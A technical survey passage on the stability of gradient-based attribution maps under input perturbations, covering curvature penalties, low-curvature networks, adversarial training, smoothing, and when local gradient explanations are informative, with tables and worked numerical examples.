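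With two classes, this eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², where p is the probability of one class and m is the difference between the two scores. The penalty therefore acts on the steepness of m, mainly near the decision boundary, and almost vanishes when the network is very confident. The formula does not include the jumps in the gradient at the network's kinks.

The method still worked in the team's tests. Under the attack described earlier on the highest-scoring pixels, the gradient maps for CIFAR-10 changed direction by 0.45 with the penalty and by 0.55 after adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to raise its loss. For the ordinary network, the gradient maps changed by 0.70 and the SmoothGrad maps by 0.62.

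Training accuracy was 81.2 per cent with the penalty and 82.9 per cent with adversarial training. In shorter runs, raising the weight of the penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy from 81 to 62 per cent and did not make the maps more stable on every measure. A rival method that penalises changes in Integrated Gradients reduced the change in the maps to 0.12, but its accuracy was 49.5 per cent, and a network that has learned little can easily have stable attributions.

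LIME users can train the network with the penalty from *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019). The method samples points around each training input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points, and adds the mean squared error of the fit to the loss. For a quadratic function, with Gaussian samples of standard deviation σ and an intercept in the fit, this error is σ⁴/2 times the sum of the squared Hessian entries. The method therefore penalises the Hessian without computing second derivatives with respect to the input, and σ sets the distance over which the model should be nearly linear.

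The explanations' fidelity to the model improved by at least 25 per cent on seven regression datasets and one medical dataset, and predictions became slightly more accurate. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, so it misses interactions between features. For example, it would not penalize the function 10x₁x₂, which is linear in each feature, even though the function's gradient has a stability constant of 10.

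### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues designed networks in 2022 to have low normalised curvature, which is

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In their work f is the training loss, not a class score. If C never exceeds c, they prove that a step of length r changes the gradient, relative to its original length, by at most cr·exp(cr). A slightly tighter limit is available:

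1. The gradient changes at a rate of at most c times its current length.
2. Its length can therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(ct) over a distance t.
3. Adding up the changes along the step gives

‖∇f(x + h) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ exp(cr) − 1

The function exp(cx) attains this limit. For short steps, both limits are close to cr.

The networks differ from ordinary ones in three ways. First, the activation is softplus shifted to equal zero at zero. As k falls, it approaches a straight line, whereas ordinary softplus grows without bound. Training adjusts k in every layer and penalises large values of k. The other two changes limit how much the linear layers and the normalisation layers stretch their inputs.

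The team justified the penalty with a theorem that bounds the network's normalised curvature by a sum over its layers. The theorem fails when slopes cancel, so the evidence for the method is experimental. For example, softplus(x) + softplus(−x) has zero slope at x = 0 but a second derivative of k/2. Only the small constant in the denominator limits its normalised curvature there, even though each layer's normalised curvature is moderate.

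The table gives averages over CIFAR-100 test images for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
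| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Direct Hessian penalty (CURE) | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

Softplus with weight decay did as well as the new design alone, with no extra overhead. The new design was useful when combined with a penalty on the gradient's length. This combination cut normalised curvature by a factor of almost 11 and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. The relative change in the gradient under random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 fell by about a factor of ten.

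Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can make different predictions. For example, classifiers that are right 77.4 and 77.3 per cent of the time could disagree on up to 45 per cent of the images.

### Recent work on training

Large learning rates may lower curvature without a penalty term. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the loss's curvature in the weights exceeds 2/η, so larger learning rates lead to flatter solutions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove that this flatness carries over to the inputs, assuming that training is near convergence and that a certain ratio between activations, weights and slopes does not fall as η rises.

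Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and found that large learning rates made gradient attributions more robust with almost no extra computation. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long. Attributions based on a transformer's attention weights often did not become more robust, and a large learning rate can make them less stable. The researchers also doubt that softer activations would help vision transformers, which already use smooth ones.

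Adversarial training mainly penalizes large slopes. For a small limit ε on the change in each pixel, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of penalty to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps, with most scores near zero. Small slopes do not guarantee low curvature, but adversarial training reduced both in measurements by Srinivas and colleagues.

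*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also from 2026, combined adversarial training with a smoothing block after the network's first stage. The block blurs each feature map (the grid of activations from one filter), mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. The team measured relative output stability, where lower values mean more stable attributions. The table gives the results for gradient maps. Imagenette contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

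| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

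Accuracy fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, far more than for the low-curvature networks. Smoothing the feature maps improved relative output stability compared with adversarial training alone, but the ordinary networks still had the best values. This measure divides by the change in the model's output, which adversarial training reduces, so it can get worse even if the attribution maps are no less stable. When the attribution maps were compared directly, before and after adding noise to the image, adversarial training made them more similar and smoothing increased the similarity further.

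For gradient maps, faithfulness stayed level or improved, as measured by how quickly accuracy fell when the highest-scoring pixels were removed. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58 per cent found the maps from the smoothed networks the most comprehensible, 27 per cent preferred those from networks with adversarial training alone, and 15 per cent preferred those from ordinary networks. The team tested the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and leaves open whether LIME and SHAP would benefit.

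### When a gradient carries no information

A user who receives only the scores cannot tell whether the model behind them is nearly linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalised this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with the set of functions the user considers possible. The prediction at x₀ rules out every function with a different output there, and the explanation rules out some of the rest. They call the explanation informative if the functions left after it have a lower Rademacher complexity than those left after the prediction alone.

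Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a set of functions is. It is how well, on average, the best-fitting function in the set matches labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss to n random inputs. If an explanation leaves this complexity unchanged, the functions still consistent with the explanation can fit arbitrary labels elsewhere just as well as before.

If the user knows only that the model is differentiable and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, the gradient is never informative. The proof modifies the best-matching function:

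1. Take the function that best matches the random labels and has the right output at x₀.
2. Choose a ball around x₀ small enough to contain none of the random inputs.
3. Bend the function inside the ball until its gradient at x₀ equals the reported one.

The match with the labels is as good as before, so the complexity has not fallen. The result still holds if the user also knows a limit on the slope, because the gradient can change arbitrarily fast within that limit. The gradient becomes informative once the curvature is limited too.

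The other solution is to add the missing knowledge to the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable gradient explanation as the gradient at x₀ together with a radius r and a number δ such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖

for all x and y within r of x₀. For a twice-differentiable function, δ is a limit on the curvature inside the ball. They prove that this report is informative for all differentiable functions with a known limit on the slope. "Informative" only means that the complexity falls, however slightly, so a report with a tiny radius can qualify and still be of no practical use.

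### An example of a report

For the wave function 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂) at A = (1, 0.05), a report could read:

- Output: 2.054
- Gradient: (2, −1.68)
- Radius r: 0.02
- Curvature bound δ within that radius: 34

For any step h no longer than 0.02, the output lies within 17‖h‖² of the straight-line prediction. Lowering the second feature by 0.02 should raise the output by 0.034, with an error of at most 0.007, and the actual rise is 0.0285. No slope can change by more than 34 × 0.02 = 0.68 within that distance, so the first slope stays positive and the second stays negative.

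The gradient alone would not support these conclusions. Adding 0.001[cos(2000(x₂ − 0.05)) − 1] to the function leaves the output and gradient at A unchanged and changes the output elsewhere by at most 0.002, but it makes the slope in x₂ positive just 0.0008 below A. The bound of 34 rules out this term because its curvature reaches 4,000.

The report doesn't cover B = (1, −0.05), which is 0.1 from A. Extending the radius to 0.1 would raise δ to 40 and allow the slopes to change by up to 4 at the edge. The sign of the second slope would then be certain only within 0.042 of A, slightly less than the distance of 0.05 at which it actually reverses.

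The same numbers also give a distance within which a ranking holds. If two scores differ in size by g, their order cannot change within g/(√2·δ) of the input, as long as that distance is no more than r. For 10x₁x₂ at P = (0.10, 0.02), the scores are 0.2 and 1.0 and δ is 10 at any radius, so feature 2 keeps the higher score within 0.057 of P. This is exactly the distance to the nearest input where the two scores are equal.

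For SmoothGrad, the earlier limits β and 0.798·G/σ are valid values of δ at every radius, but they apply to the smoothed function f_σ rather than to the model itself. At σ = 0.2, the smoothed scores at A are (2, −0.001) and hardly change with the input, although the model's own second slope there is −1.68. A small δ for a smoothed attribution therefore gives little information about the model unless the report also gives a limit on the smoothing bias.

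In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant up to the nearest kink, so a report can set r to the distance to that kink and δ to zero. In trained networks, this distance may be very small. For softplus networks, the bound from the weight norms gives a valid δ, but it may be far too high. Sampling the Hessian inside the ball gives an estimate of δ that may be too low.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) also attaches a radius to an attribution, but this radius, r, is measured in revealed features, as in the guarantee of Xue and colleagues. The paper reports what share of the possible ways to reveal up to r extra features leave the prediction unchanged.

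Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could provide the additional information when they explain a decision, for example under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. A user who can only query the model cannot fully check such a report, because a narrow ripple could always lie between the inputs the user has tried.
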